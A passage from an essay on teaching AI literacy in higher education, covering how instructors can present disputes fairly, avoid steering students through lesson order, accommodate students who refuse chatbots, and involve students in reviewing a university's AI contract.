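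An instructor can be fair without giving every claim equal time. The evidence has settled some disputes, such as whether a model's correct answers are all accidents, and an instructor should say so. Others, such as how often screening violent material causes lasting illness, remain open because the facts are missing. Others, like the one over exploitation, are partly about values. Students should know which kind of dispute they are studying, because more research could resolve some of them but not others.

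The order of a lesson can also push students towards an answer. In slides published by Contact North, the educator Maha Bali asks people which metaphor they would use for AI. The slides refer to an article she co-wrote on metaphors such as an assistant, a parrot and a "colonizing loudspeaker". The exercise is good because each metaphor emphasizes some features of AI and hides others. "Assistant" suggests usefulness but hides the errors, and "parrot" does the reverse. But on the slide just before the question, Bali reminds the audience that many companies claiming to use AI for good have also supported war crimes, surveillance or the exploitation of workers. People who have just read that are probably less likely to choose "assistant". An instructor could ask for metaphors first, discuss the companies afterwards, and then ask who wants to change their answer.

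Instructors don't have to hide their opinions, but they can wait to share them until students have worked through the evidence. They can also mark the reasoning rather than the conclusion. Suppose an assignment is about whether the university should renew its chatbot contract. The instructor could give marks for accurate, dated figures, for explaining what each figure leaves out, and for answering the best argument on the other side. Students for and against renewal could then both get full marks.

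### Students who refuse AI and students who need it

Instructors can expect more students to refuse to use chatbots. Higdon cites a November 2026 New York Times article whose headline describes a growing anti-AI movement on American campuses. A student who refuses can still learn to find a chatbot's errors if the instructor gives her saved answers to check. She would look up the references and correct the false claims like everyone else, without opening an account or sending the company any data. This alternative should take the same amount of work and count for the same marks, and she shouldn't have to defend her beliefs in front of the class to get it.

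A student who refuses to use AI should still learn what it can do. A good course may change her mind if she thinks chatbots are useless, but it probably won't if she objects to how companies obtained their training data. Some courses can't offer a full alternative to using AI because that is the skill they teach. The university should tell students this before they enrol, and think hard before making such a course compulsory.

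Other students have little choice about using AI, because an employer or a placement requires it. Pham (2026), in *Knowing how to use AI tools is not the same*, argues that colleges should design every AI literacy programme with employers and judge it by what students can do afterwards. Belic and Maheshwari (2026), in *Reshaping universities to suit the untested AI economy is wrong*, object that rushing AI into every part of the curriculum ignores the purpose of higher education. Ithaka S+R's *AI Skills for College Graduates* examines how differently employers and teachers rank AI skills. Employers can say what a new accountant has to do with AI in her first month, but they are less well placed to decide what she should know about the software's costs, some of which fall on people they have no contact with.

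An instructor teaching about costs shouldn't shame that accountant for using a tool she didn't choose. She will get more from learning what she can influence at work, such as whether a smaller model would do the job, which client records must stay out of it, and who checks the results. The instructor also shouldn't tell her that these skills will keep her employed, because that would repeat the literacy myth.

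Students can also help decide how a course uses AI. In *Emergent Technology, Emergent Critique* (Ojeda-Ramirez, Durall Gazulla and Peppler, 2026), three Californian school pupils and three teachers spent five weeks negotiating how their classes would use generative AI and teach about it. A study of six people can only show that such a negotiation is possible. A university class could do something similar with its institution's AI contract by finding out what it costs, what the company may do with students' data, and how hard it would be to leave. Both students who refuse to use the chatbot and those who depend on it would have reasons to care about the answers.
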